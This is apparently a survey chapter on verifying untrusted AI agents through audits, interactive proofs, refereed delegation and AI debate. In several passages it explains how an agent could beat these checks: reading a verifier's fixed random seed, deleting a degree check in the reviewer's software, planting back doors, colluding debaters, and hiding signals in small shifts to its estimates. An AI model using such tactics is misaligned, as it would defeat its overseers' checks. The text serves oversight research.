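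A real audit may miss a lie. If it finds one with probability *d*, deterring the agent requires the product *ad* to exceed *g*/(*g* + *F*). In the example, audits that find half of all lies must cover more than one report in five, and audits that find only one lie in ten can't deter the agent even if they cover every report. As with soundness, the worst case matters, so *d* should be the detection rate for the lies that the audits are worst at finding.

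False alarms weaken deterrence less, but they penalize honest agents. If an audit wrongly flags a true report one time in ten, the required audit rate in the example rises only from 10% to about 11%. But an honest agent then loses an average of about 0.1 per report, a tenth of what it would gain from a successful lie.

The penalty must also matter to the agent. Raising *F* from 9 to 99 cuts the necessary audits to one in a hundred only if the agent cares about the larger penalty. An AI agent has no savings to confiscate, and a low score after deployment is no penalty unless the agent cares about the score or its developer uses it in further training. The verifier may also misjudge *g*. If the agent wants to plant a back door in the program and values success at 1,000, a penalty of 9 deters it only if the verifier audits more than 99% of its changes.

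### Explanatory Equilibrium

In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) apply the audit argument to explanations that language models give one another. They note that an unaudited explanation may be no better than cheap talk. In their model, a proposer submits an action with a short text and a few structured claims that a program can check. A validator audits the claims with a fixed probability and accepts or rejects the proposal. If honest and dishonest explanations take the same effort to write, their condition for deterrence is the one above, with the probability of detection in place of *a*.

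They tested the scheme in a simulated trading firm, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, now an old model, playing both a trader and a risk manager. The trader states whether it intends to hedge (offset an existing risk) or speculate, whether the trade stays within two risk limits, and how confident it is. About half of the cases are ambiguous, meaning the trade obeys the limits but comes within 8% of them. They ran each setting for 200 episodes with each of five random seeds.

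When the trader submitted only the trade, the risk manager approved about 9% of the ambiguous cases with no audits and none with constant audits. With the structured claims, it approved more than 96% of them at every audit rate. At an audit rate of 30%, the two agents' combined payoff was 1.61 with claims and 0.13 without them.

The rules of the simulation explain much of this improvement. The risk manager is instructed to reject borderline trades that come without checkable claims, but every ambiguous trade is acceptable, so a manager that approved everything would have scored 100% on the ambiguous trades. Audits contributed little, since the claims raised the combined payoff by 1.40 without audits and by 1.48 at the 30% audit rate.

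Bańka and Chudziak also varied the trader's incentives while keeping the audit rate at 30%. In the table, the detection rates needed for deterrence follow from their condition, and "bad approvals" means the share of approved trades that broke the limits.

| Setting | Gain from a bad approval | Loss if detected | Detection rate needed | Bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
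| High temptation | 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| Strict punishment | 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

Even if every audit exposed every lie, a 30% audit rate would deter a payoff-maximising trader only under strict punishment. Yet bad approvals were rare in all three settings and also stayed below 1% without audits. Bańka and Chudziak take the results as evidence that audits restrain deception. A simpler reading is that GPT-4.1 made little attempt to exploit its incentives, or that the approval rules filtered out most bad trades anyway. Either way, the experiment provides little evidence about an agent that does calculate what a lie would earn.

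The results on audits that check fewer claims have a similar problem. When the manager checked one randomly chosen claim per audit, 0.6% of approvals were bad, compared with 1.2% when it checked two and 1.0% when it checked all four. Bańka and Chudziak suggest that the prospect of a spot check was enough to keep the trader honest. However, the manager found no violations in the one-claim audits but found them in 26% of the full audits. Some of the checks compare claims with one another, so a one-claim audit may be unable to detect some inconsistencies.

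Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they tested one model with fixed prompts in one-off encounters, and that their auditor always had access to the truth. They also didn't test a trader that explained itself in free text alone, so they can't separate the value of structured claims from the value of the extra information.

The assumption about the auditor matters most for the claim about intent. The simulation assigns the trader an intention at the start of each episode, so the auditor can compare the stated intention with the assigned one. The auditor of a real agent can recalculate a trade's risk but has no record of the agent's intention to compare with the stated one.

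## One prover questioned at random

Audits deter lying only if the auditor can find out the truth, which a weak verifier often can't do. In an interactive proof, the verifier instead asks questions whose answers it already knows or can check with little computation. A prover with a false claim has a high probability of failing these questions, even if it wants only to be believed.

### Telling two graphs apart

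A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the renaming, which the verifier can check quickly. To show that they are not, it would seem to need to rule out every renaming, and for graphs with 20 points there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, found an efficient interactive proof for this claim, which is not known to be in NP. Kalai (2025), in *Lecture 17*, sets it out in three steps:

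1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, renames its points at random and sends the result.
2. The prover replies with the graph that it thinks the verifier picked.
3. The verifier accepts if the reply is right.

Suppose one graph is a hexagon and the other is a pair of separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, and every point is joined to two others. The hexagon stays in one piece however the verifier renames its points, so the prover can always tell which graph it has received. If both graphs were hexagons, the renamed graph would be equally likely to have come from either, and even a prover with unlimited computing power could only guess. It would pass one round with probability 1/2 and twenty rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

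A verifier that follows these steps learns only that the graphs differ. It already knew the right reply to each question, so the replies don't reveal where the graphs differ. A proof is called zero-knowledge if it has this property even when the verifier departs from the protocol. Goldreich and his co-authors show that every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption exists.

The graph protocol works only if the coin toss stays secret, since a prover that sees it always passes. Other protocols let the prover see every toss, but only after it has sent the message that the toss will test. According to Goldreich and colleagues, Goldwasser and Sipser proved that any interactive proof with secret tosses can be converted into one with public tosses, with at most two extra messages.

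### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, uses public coin tosses. The prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs made up of zeros and ones. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ such inputs, but the verifier needs to evaluate the polynomial only once.

One example is the polynomial *g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 3*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ over the field with 97 elements. Arithmetic in this field uses the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and replaces any larger result with its remainder on division by 97. The four values of *g* on 0/1 inputs are 0, 2, 1 and 6, so the true total is 9.

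An honest prover first sums *g* over the second input and leaves the first as an unknown *X*. This gives *g*(*X*, 0) + *g*(*X*, 1) = 5*X* + 2. The verifier checks that the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 7, add up to 9. It then picks a random element of the field, say 20. Since 5 × 20 + 2 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 5, the prover now has to show that *g*(20, 0) + *g*(20, 1) is 5. It sends *g*(20, *X*) = 62*X* + 20. The verifier checks that the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 5 in the field, and picks another random element, say 7. Finally, the verifier works out *g*(20, 7) for itself and compares it with the value of the prover's second polynomial at 7.

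A prover that claims a total of 10 can't send 5*X* + 2, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 9. It may send 6*X* + 2 instead, which passes this check. The difference between the two polynomials is *X*, so they agree only at *X* = 0. If the verifier picks 0, which has probability 1/97, the prover's next claim is true and it can answer honestly from then on. Otherwise, the prover has to defend a new false claim.

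| | Claimed total 9 | Claimed total 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 5*X* + 2 | 6*X* + 2 |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Its value at 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Second message | 62*X* + 20 | 82*X* + 20 |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Its value at 7 | 66 | 12 |
| Verifier's own value for *g*(20, 7) | 66 | 66 |
| Verdict | Accept | Reject |

Whichever false line the lying prover sends, it agrees with the true line at one point at most, and the prover must choose it before seeing the random number. The prover therefore has one chance in 97 of escaping detection in each of the two rounds, or about 2.05% in all.

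In general, let *g* have *n* variables and degree at most *d* in each. Two different one-variable polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a false message survives a round with probability at most *d*/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. Over *n* rounds, a false total survives with probability at most *nd*/|F|, which is 2/97, or about 2.06%, in the example. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) includes a full proof of this bound.

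The verifier can reduce the error further by working in a larger field. *The multivariate sumcheck protocol* gives the example of a field with about 2²⁵⁶ elements, a size common in cryptography. With a thousand variables and degree ten in each, the verifier would then accept a false total with probability below 10⁻⁷³.

Sum-check also spreads errors widely enough for the verifier to catch them with random questions. The total in the example is wrong by just one, but the first message that supports it is wrong at 96 of the 97 points the verifier might pick.

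### From counting to PSPACE

Polynomials can represent logical formulas, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, "*x* or *y*" becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*, and "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*. The formula "(*x* or *y*) and *z*", which served as an example for rational proofs, becomes (*x* + *y* − *xy*)*z*. This polynomial equals 1 for each assignment that makes the formula true and 0 for every other assignment. Adding up its values over all assignments therefore gives the number that make the formula true, which is three.

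Sum-check can therefore prove exact counts. Under the Brier payment, a prover lost almost nothing by miscounting by one. In sum-check, the bound on the chance that a false total is accepted is the same whether the total is off by one or by more. The field must be larger than the largest possible count, since 3 and 100 are the same number in a field with 97 elements.

In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof that the method extends to every problem in PSPACE. A typical one is whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. The player can if there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move, and so on to a win. If each move is a choice between 0 and 1, "for every reply" becomes the product of two values, and "there is a move" becomes the formula for "or". Each of these operations can double the degree of the polynomial, so the protocol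 needs extra steps to keep the degree low.

One prover can't establish more than this, because a computer with polynomial memory, given enough time, can work through every possible conversation and calculate the best chance any prover has of being accepted. The class of claims that one prover can establish to a randomised verifier, called IP, is therefore equal to PSPACE.

This theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power. For a formula with 50 variables, the honest prover must add up about 10¹⁵ values before it sends its first message. An AI agent can't do this for much larger formulas, even if it is honest.

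### Checking delegated work

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum ask what a verifier can learn from an honest prover that runs in polynomial time. One of their examples is SETI@home, a project in which volunteers' computers searched radio data for signs of extraterrestrial life. A volunteer could skip the work and report finding nothing. Similarly, a coding agent could skip a large test suite and report that every test passed. The reviewer could run the tests itself, so a proof is useful only if checking it takes much less work than running them.

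Earlier protocols didn't help with this. Even for easy problems, their honest provers needed more than polynomial time, because they turned the whole computation into one algebraic expression. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum instead treat the computation as a circuit, in which each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer before it. The protocol works backwards from the output:

1. The prover states the output.
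2. A polynomial of low degree encodes the values of all the gates in a layer. Its value at any point is a weighted sum that depends on the values in the preceding layer. The prover and verifier can therefore use sum-check to reduce a claim about one point in this layer to claims about two points in the preceding one.
3. A further exchange merges these two claims into one, and the two parties repeat the process for the preceding layer.
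4. Once they reach the input, the verifier checks the last claim for itself.

The prover supplies the few values the verifier needs from the middle of the circuit, so the verifier never computes any of the values there itself. A false value at one layer leads, with high probability, to a false claim about the next layer.

Let *n* be the length of the input, *S* the number of gates and *D* the number of layers. The protocol is doubly efficient: the prover's time is polynomial in *S*, and the verifier's is *n* multiplied by a polynomial in *D* and log *S*. For a computation with a trillion gates in a thousand layers, *D* is 1,000 and log *S* is about 40. The verifier always accepts a true claim. In the basic theorem, it accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2, even if the prover has unlimited computing power, and repeating the protocol reduces that probability.

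The verifier saves more time when more of the work can be done in parallel. Thousands of independent tests suit the protocol because they form a wide, shallow circuit. If every step of a computation needs the result of the step before, the circuit has about as many layers as steps, and the verifier may save no time. The circuit must also have a short description, because reading every gate would take the verifier about as long as running the computation.

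Such protocols took a long time to become practical. Thaler estimates that naive implementations of the early theory would have taken the prover trillions of years, even for very short computations. He and two colleagues later built the first working system based on the layered protocol. He reports large improvements over the following decade, although producing a proof can still take the prover much more work than the computation itself.

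### Committing to a proof by hashing

A verifier that needs only computational soundness can check computations of any depth. The method starts from a probabilistically checkable proof, a long proof written in a redundant format. Because of the redundancy, any attempted proof of a false claim has errors in many places, and the verifier can catch them by reading a few symbols at random.

This works only if the proof is fixed before the verifier chooses where to look. A prover that answers over a network could make up each symbol after it hears the question. The verifier could prevent this by storing the whole proof, but the proof may be longer than the computation.

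Joe Kilian solved the problem with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string. The prover splits its proof into blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one string, the root, remains. It sends the root to the verifier, which picks random positions to inspect. For each position, the prover sends the block and the neighbouring hashes along the path to the root, and the verifier recomputes the root from them. A proof with a million blocks needs about 20 neighbouring hashes for each position, or 640 bytes if each hash has 256 bits.

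Once the prover has sent the root, it can change a block only if it finds a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. Collisions must exist, since there are more possible inputs than hashes. A prover with unlimited computing power could find one and cheat, so the method can't be statistically sound. Its soundness instead depends on the assumption that no feasible computation finds a collision. With 256-bit hashes, a brute-force search takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. At a billion billion attempts per second, this would take about ten trillion years.

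This assumption lets the verifier check any claim in NP, however many layers the computation has. The verifier's running time is close to linear in the length of the input, and the number of rounds is constant. Chen and colleagues' version generates a new key for the hash function at the start, so the prover can't prepare a collision in advance.

Silvio Micali removed the conversation. In his scheme, the prover hashes its own root to find out which positions it must open, then writes everything down as a single certificate that anyone can check. This lets a dishonest prover test false proofs in private. If one in a million passes, it can try about a million variations and publish only one that passes. Twenty rounds of the graph protocol may be enough when the prover gets only one attempt in front of a verifier, but a written certificate needs a far smaller error.

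Micali's analysis also treats the hash function's outputs as truly random, which is a stronger assumption than that collisions are infeasible to find. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum consider it highly questionable that any actual function can replace a truly random one in general.

Kilian's protocol shows that a claim is true and that the prover has a valid proof of it. It is an "argument of knowledge", which means that someone who could run a successful prover repeatedly from the same point could extract a valid proof from it. This matters when a claim is trivially true. For example, every hash may have some password that produces it, so a user who wants to log in has to show that she knows one. The protocol does not show that an agent used the proof to reach its answer.

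An AI agent can't make 2¹²⁸ attempts on finite hardware, but one that is better at mathematics than the people who judged the hash function safe might find a shortcut. Its false proofs would then look exactly like true ones. The layered protocol avoids this risk because its soundness doesn't depend on any problem being hard. For claims about shallow computations, a cautious verifier has good reason to prefer it despite the extra rounds.

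### What must hold before the verifier can trust the result

All of these methods need a formally specified claim, which is the difficulty Aaronson raised. A circuit can check that a program passes 40,000 tests, but a proof that it passed doesn't show that they were the right tests. Researchers have trained models to produce proofs of this kind, but only for precisely defined claims. Sum-check also needs a formula that it can evaluate at points such as 20, where "true" and "false" have no meaning, so it does not work if part of the computation is a human judgement.

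The verifier also needs randomness that the prover can't foresee. Suppose the prover in the 97-element example knows that the verifier's first choice will be 20. It can then claim a total of 10 and send the constant 5 as its first message. The values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, as required, and the value at 20 matches the true value, 5. The prover can answer honestly from there, and the verifier is certain to accept the false total. A code-writing agent could do this if the reviewer's program generated its random numbers from a fixed seed that the agent could read.

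Reusing random choices is just as dangerous. In Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's version of their protocol for circuits with no short description, the verifier studies the circuit beforehand and keeps a small amount of data based on the random choices it will make. Using this data a second time, even with a different input, compromises soundness because the first conversation has revealed those choices.

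Finally, the verifier must run exactly as specified, because even a small omission can void the guarantee. In sum-check, it has to confirm that each message has a low enough degree. If it skips this step in the example, the prover can send a polynomial of degree 96 that equals 3 at *X* = 0 and agrees with 5*X* + 2 everywhere else. The values at 0 and 1 are then 3 and 7, which add up to the false total of 10. The lie survives unless the verifier picks 0, so the prover's chance of getting through the first round rises from 1/97 to 96/97. The theorem doesn't protect against an agent that can edit the reviewer's software, since such an agent could delete the check.

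## Two provers, kept apart or set against each other

A single prover can shape each answer to fit the questions it has already heard. The methods in the last section limit this with algebra, or with a hash that fixes a long proof in advance. A verifier with two provers has simpler options. It can question them separately and compare their answers, as a detective does with two suspects. This works even if both provers are liars with the same aim, provided they can't communicate. The verifier can also reward each prover for exposing the other's errors. In that case the provers can hear all the questions and each other's answers, but at least one of them must want to expose the error.

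### Comparing separate answers

Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced proofs with separated provers in 1988. Suppose two provers claim that a graph has a valid colouring, meaning that each point is red, green or blue and no line joins two points of the same colour. They may agree on a plan beforehand, but once the questions start, neither can learn what the verifier asks the other. Each round has three steps:

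1. The verifier picks a line at random and asks the first prover for the colours of both ends.
2. It picks one of these ends at random and asks the second prover for its colour.
3. It accepts if the first prover named two different colours and the second prover's answer matches.

A single prover could name two different colours for any line, because its answers wouldn't have to come from one colouring. The second prover is asked about one point and doesn't know which line it came from, so its answers form one fixed colouring of the whole graph. If no valid colouring exists, that colouring gives some line the same colour at both ends. When the verifier picks that line, the first prover must name two different colours to pass. It then contradicts the second prover about at least one end, and the verifier compares that end half the time.

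For example, four points with a line between every pair have no valid colouring. This graph has six lines, so the provers fail each round with probability at least 1/12, and they have less than a 1% chance of passing 53 rounds. In a graph with a million lines, the chance of catching them may be only one in two million per round. This is the same weakness as in the conference schedule with a single conflict.

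In the remedy that Babai, Fortnow and Lund published in 1991, the provers encode their proof with polynomials, as in sum-check, so that a false proof has errors almost everywhere. A polynomial-time verifier can then check exponentially long proofs, such as a colouring of a graph that has 2¹⁰⁰ points but a short description. Separated provers can thus establish exactly the claims in NEXP, a result written as MIP = NEXP.

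### Finding where two computations part

A second prover can also be set against the first, and this method needs no polynomials. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) consider a client that gives the same computation to several servers. Their approach, refereed delegation, guarantees that the client finds the correct answer if at least one server is honest. It works for any efficiently computable function.

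Suppose two servers start from the same state, meaning the same contents of memory, and run the same program for 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps, but report different results. A referee asks each for a hash of its state after step 524,288. If the hashes match, the servers diverged in the second half of the run. Otherwise, they diverged in the first half. The referee then asks for hashes at the middle of that half, and so on. If one server began to cheat at step 700,000, the hashes match at step 524,288, differ at 786,432, match at 655,360 and differ at 720,896.

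After 20 rounds, one step remains. The servers agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it, so the referee carries out that step and sees who is wrong. A step usually touches only a few cells of memory, and with a hash tree like Kilian's, the servers can show those cells without sending the rest. The honest server can't lose, because every step it reports is correct.

Unlike the layered protocol, bisection easily handles a computation in which each step depends on the one before, because doubling the computation's length adds only one round. The computation has to be run at least twice, but this can still take much less work than producing a proof. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) estimate that a cryptographic proof of a machine-learning computation takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself, while the total overhead of refereed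 delegation is less than a factor of ten.

Their system settles disputes about how a neural network was trained. The referee compares hashes of saved checkpoints to find the training step where two trainers diverged, then looks for the first operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication, on which they differ. Checking this operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If the trainers save 20 checkpoints at each level of the search, they have to repeat less than 6% of the training.

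The servers' results must match bit for bit, or the referee may rule against an honest server. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different chips add numbers in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that fixes the order, which increases the running time of a small language model by about 60%.

*Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the idea to judging the quality of black-box models. The learner can't see how the models work, but it gets help from two competing provers, one of which is honest. With their help, its assessment takes fewer resources and is much more accurate.

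### Debate

The honest prover still has to be created, and *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes to do this by training two agents on a game in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. The agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. They may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either agent to lie. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

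In one of their examples, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. Each debater gives only the reply they expect to be hardest to answer, rather than everything that matters about the two places. The judge therefore hears one line of argument out of an enormous tree of possible ones. Similarly, a novice can tell who won a game of Go by counting the score, without understanding the moves.

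To find out how much such a game can settle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program. They show that with optimal play, debate can then decide every problem in PSPACE. The proof uses logical formulas with quantifiers, the phrases "there is" and "for every". Take this one:

*There is an x such that, for every y, there is a z for which (x or y) is true and z differs from y.*

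Alice chooses a value wherever the formula has "there is", Bob chooses wherever it has "for every", and the judge checks the result. Alice can always win by setting *x* to true, waiting for Bob to choose *y*, and giving *z* the opposite value, so the formula is true. If she had to choose *z* before Bob chose *y*, he could copy her value and win, so the corresponding formula is false. In general, Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true, which follows from the meaning of the quantifiers.

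Another bisection turns any PSPACE problem into a game like this. If *S* bits are enough to describe the whole state of a program, the program has at most 2^*S* states, so if it ever stops, it does so within 2^*S* steps. Alice claims that it ends with the answer "yes". She names the state halfway through, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this until one step remains for the judge to check. Each round can be written as "there is a midpoint such that, for every half, …" in a formula. With *S* = 1,000, the debate takes 1,000 rounds, although the program could run for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

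Like a single prover, debate can't establish anything outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can try every line of play in turn.

Most of this mathematics is older than the proposal. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved the central equivalence in 1981 for "alternating" machines, in which two players take turns making the choices, one wanting the machine to accept and the other wanting it to reject. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, also trace the idea to 1997 work by Feige and Kilian. They had two provers compete before a polynomial-time verifier, and used algebra to settle PSPACE problems in fewer rounds than standard interactive proofs.

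Debate reaches no further than a single prover, so its advantage lies in how simple the judge's work becomes. Where sum-check needs polynomials, the judge in a debate can settle a count with simple addition, as Irving and colleagues explain for prime numbers. There are six primes from 0 to 15. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven:

| Range | Alice's count | True count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
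|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

The judge adds each pair of counts and finally tests whether 15 is prime. Alice loses with certainty, not just with high probability as in sum-check. But Bob has to know which half is wrong, and for very long ranges that takes more computing power than any real agent has.

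Bisection also assumes that each step has only one correct outcome. If a program tosses 1,000 coins, Alice can claim that they all came up heads. That sequence is extremely unlikely, but Bob can't show that any single toss is wrong, because each one could have come up heads. Irving and colleagues note that fixing the random numbers in advance solves this in theory, but they doubt that real agents could learn to play the resulting game.

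### Cross-examination

A debater can also escape refutation by using words ambiguously. Suppose Alice argues that a web page is safe because every request comes from a user and every user has entered a password. If Bob disputes the first premise, she says "user" means anyone who visits the site. If he disputes the second, she says it means someone who has logged in. Bob can dispute only one premise, and whichever he picks is true under the definition she then gives.

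*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 that led to a remedy called cross-examination. Bob may question a copy of Alice from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has to define "user" without knowing which premise Bob will dispute. If it answers "anyone who visits", Bob quotes this to the judge and disputes the premise about passwords. An operator can make such a copy by restarting a program from a saved state, which is impossible with a human witness.

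Cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Suppose Alice claims that a graph with 2¹⁰⁰ points has a valid colouring. The colouring is too long to write down, and in an ordinary debate she could make up two different colours for the ends of whichever line Bob asked about. With cross-examination, Bob asks one copy of Alice for the colour at one end of a line and another copy for the colour at the other end. Neither copy sees the other's question or answer, so they must both answer from a single colouring. If they don't, Bob can ask several copies the same question and show the judge that their answers differ.

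If the graph has no valid colouring, Bob picks a line with the same colour at both ends and shows the judge the two answers. The separated provers needed an algebraic code because the verifier picked lines at random and could easily miss a lone error. Bob looks for the error himself, so he can expose even one bad line among 2¹⁰⁰. The same method works for any other claim in NEXP, because a proof of it can be written so that every error shows up in a few symbols.

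### How little the judge has to read

Human judges are expensive, so the amount of a debate they have to read matters more than its length. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits a judge has to inspect to decide it correctly, counting bits of both the original input and the debate.

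They first consider questions that a circuit of two-input logic gates can answer. Suppose Alice claims the circuit outputs 0 and Bob claims it outputs 1.

1. Alice writes down a value for every gate.
2. Bob names one gate. He chooses a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs or, if Alice gave the output gate the value 1, the output gate itself.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, then the value of that gate and of its two inputs. It rules for Bob if the value is wrong, or if this is the output gate and its value is 1. Otherwise, it rules for Alice.

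If the output really is 0, Alice writes down the true values and Bob has nothing to point to. If the output is 1, Alice can write down the true values, including the 1 at the output, which Bob then points to. Otherwise she has to write at least one false value, and Bob works through the circuit from the inputs until he reaches the first gate with a false value. The inputs to this gate are correct, so its value can't follow from them, and the judge will see the error.

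Identifying one gate in a circuit with *s* gates takes log₂ *s* bits, and the three values add 3 more, for a total of log₂ *s* + 3. For 2²⁰ gates, the judge reads 23 bits, although Alice has written down more than a million. The method saves nothing on very small circuits. For example, the formula "(*x* or *y*) and *z*" has two gates, so the judge reads four bits, but it could evaluate the formula itself by reading the three inputs.

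For shallow circuits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove another bound, equal to the number of layers plus one. Alice and Bob trace a path from the output back to a single input. If Alice claims that an AND gate outputs 0, she must name one of its inputs that is 0. If she claims that an OR gate outputs 0, Bob names one of its inputs that he says is 1. With ten layers, the judge reads ten moves and one bit of the original input.

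The same trick shortens every debate that a polynomial-time judge can decide. Such a judge is equivalent to a circuit whose size is polynomial in *n*, the length of the input. After the debate, Alice writes out every step of the judge's computation, and Bob points to a step he claims is wrong. The real judge checks only that step and reads O(log *n*) bits, because the logarithm of a polynomial in *n* is O(log *n*). Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, that debates needing only O(log *n*) bits can decide nothing beyond PSPACE, if the judge may use a short table of advice that depends only on the input's length.

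No judge can do much better. Each bit a judge reads can send it to one of two places next, so a judge that reads *q* bits has fewer than 2^*q* places it could look. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, so *q* must be at least log₂ *n*. A judge that chooses at random where to look, and may err up to a third of the time, still needs to read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits.

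Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that about 20 queries are enough for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. Their proof doesn't quite support this, because 20 is roughly the minimum and the upper bound depends on the size of the original judge's circuit. If that circuit has *n*² gates, or a trillion, the bound is 43 queries, which is still very few. But it would be difficult to prove that a problem needs many more queries than the minimum. Proving that a problem in NP needs log₂ *n* + 6 queries would show that its circuits need at least 8*n* gates, and the best proven lower bound for an explicit problem is about 5*n*.

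A human may need an hour to understand one disputed step, so the number of bits read doesn't measure how long the judge takes. The result also depends heavily on Bob. A judge that reads 23 bits out of a million sees only the gate Bob chose, so a false claim wins if he points to a correct gate.

### When the opponents cooperate

In a debate, soundness holds whatever Alice does, but only if Bob plays well. Completeness requires a capable Alice and must hold whatever Bob does. A debate can therefore fail if the two agents cooperate or if neither notices an error.

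Separated provers are the least vulnerable to this. The analysis of the colouring game already allows them to agree on a plan to deceive the verifier, so it doesn't matter if they are copies of one model with the same goals. They can defeat the verifier only by communicating during the questioning, for instance through a shared file. If they can communicate freely, they are in effect a single prover, because the first can name two different colours for each line and the second can repeat the right one. Shared ignorance doesn't harm soundness either, since the provers can't give consistent answers about a colouring that doesn't exist, whatever they believe.

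In refereed delegation, if two servers return the same wrong result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. Arun and colleagues note that if several dishonest servers return different results, the referee will expose all but one and accept the remaining server's result. Adding servers helps only if it makes it more likely that at least one is honest.

The main argument that debaters won't collude is that if every gain for Alice is an equal loss for Bob, no bargain can leave both better off. Irving and colleagues argue that this is still true when agents remember earlier debates, because trading favours across debates doesn't increase their combined reward. They also warn against rewarding both agents when both seem honest. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so the two could collude on statements that are consistent with each other but false.

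This reply assumes that the agents care only about winning. Suppose the winner of a debate gets 1 and the loser gets −1, and Alice claims that a change containing a back door is safe. If Bob knows about the back door and says nothing, he gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. Two copies of a model that both value the back door at more than 2 will therefore cooperate, although the debate game is zero-sum. Higher stakes would deter them only if they cared about the stakes. Penalties in audits had the same problem. An agent might also change the rewards. Irving and colleagues consider an Alice that hacks the debate software so that both agents win forever. Bob could win the debate by reporting her attempt, but he would do so only if he still preferred an ordinary victory to what she is offering.

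An agent can also pursue an outside aim without losing any debates. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, model a debater that values both winning and some hidden objective. They study a type of debate in which Alice estimates a probability at each step and the judge tolerates small errors. She can shade her estimates slightly up or down to convey information unrelated to the question. Each signal is faint, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while the verdict remains correct. In principle, two debaters could also use this tolerance to coordinate. Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also look for errors that persist over several rounds, which limits how much Alice can convey but gives the verifier more work.

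Shared blind spots are harder to deal with, because they don't depend on incentives. Suppose Alice unknowingly makes a false claim 5% of the time and Bob overlooks 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent, a false claim gets through in 0.25% of debates. If Bob is a copy of Alice and overlooks exactly what she overlooked, a false claim gets through in 5% of debates, the same rate as without Bob.

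Yet copies have an advantage against deliberate lies. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both debaters so that they are equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. They also suggest letting each agent see the other's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it works. They think this would make an intentional lie trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. This access wouldn't help Bob if Alice sincerely believed her mistake. An opponent from another developer might notice the mistake, but it might also be weaker, and it could miss the mistake too if both models learned from similar data.

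Bob's skill may also decline during training. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both agents learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies because they no longer meet any, and become easy to deceive when one starts lying again. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles. A developer could also plant known errors in Alice's arguments and measure how many Bob reports, although a good score wouldn't guarantee that he finds kinds of errors the developer didn't think to plant.

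Chen and colleagues point out that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that this may not be realistic. They therefore return to a single prover and look for proofs that still work when the computation has to consult human judgement.

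## When the judge is a human who can only be asked questions

A reviewer can read a contract clause and decide whether it is fair, but nobody can write down the circuit that produces this decision. Theorists therefore treat the human as an oracle that both the prover and the verifier can question. The verifier is usually a program that follows fixed rules and occasionally asks the human a question.

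A result relativises if it still holds when every party has access to the same oracle. The result that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE relativises, but the theorem that a single prover can do the same does not, because its proof relies on algebra.

### Questions that do not exist

For example, a human judge might answer four yes-or-no questions, numbered (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), while a prover claims to know how many of the answers are yes. In sum-check over the field with 97 elements, the verifier's last step is to compute a value at a random point such as (20, 7). If it had a formula for the answers, it could substitute these numbers. But it can't ask the human for the value at (20, 7), because the human can answer only the four numbered questions.

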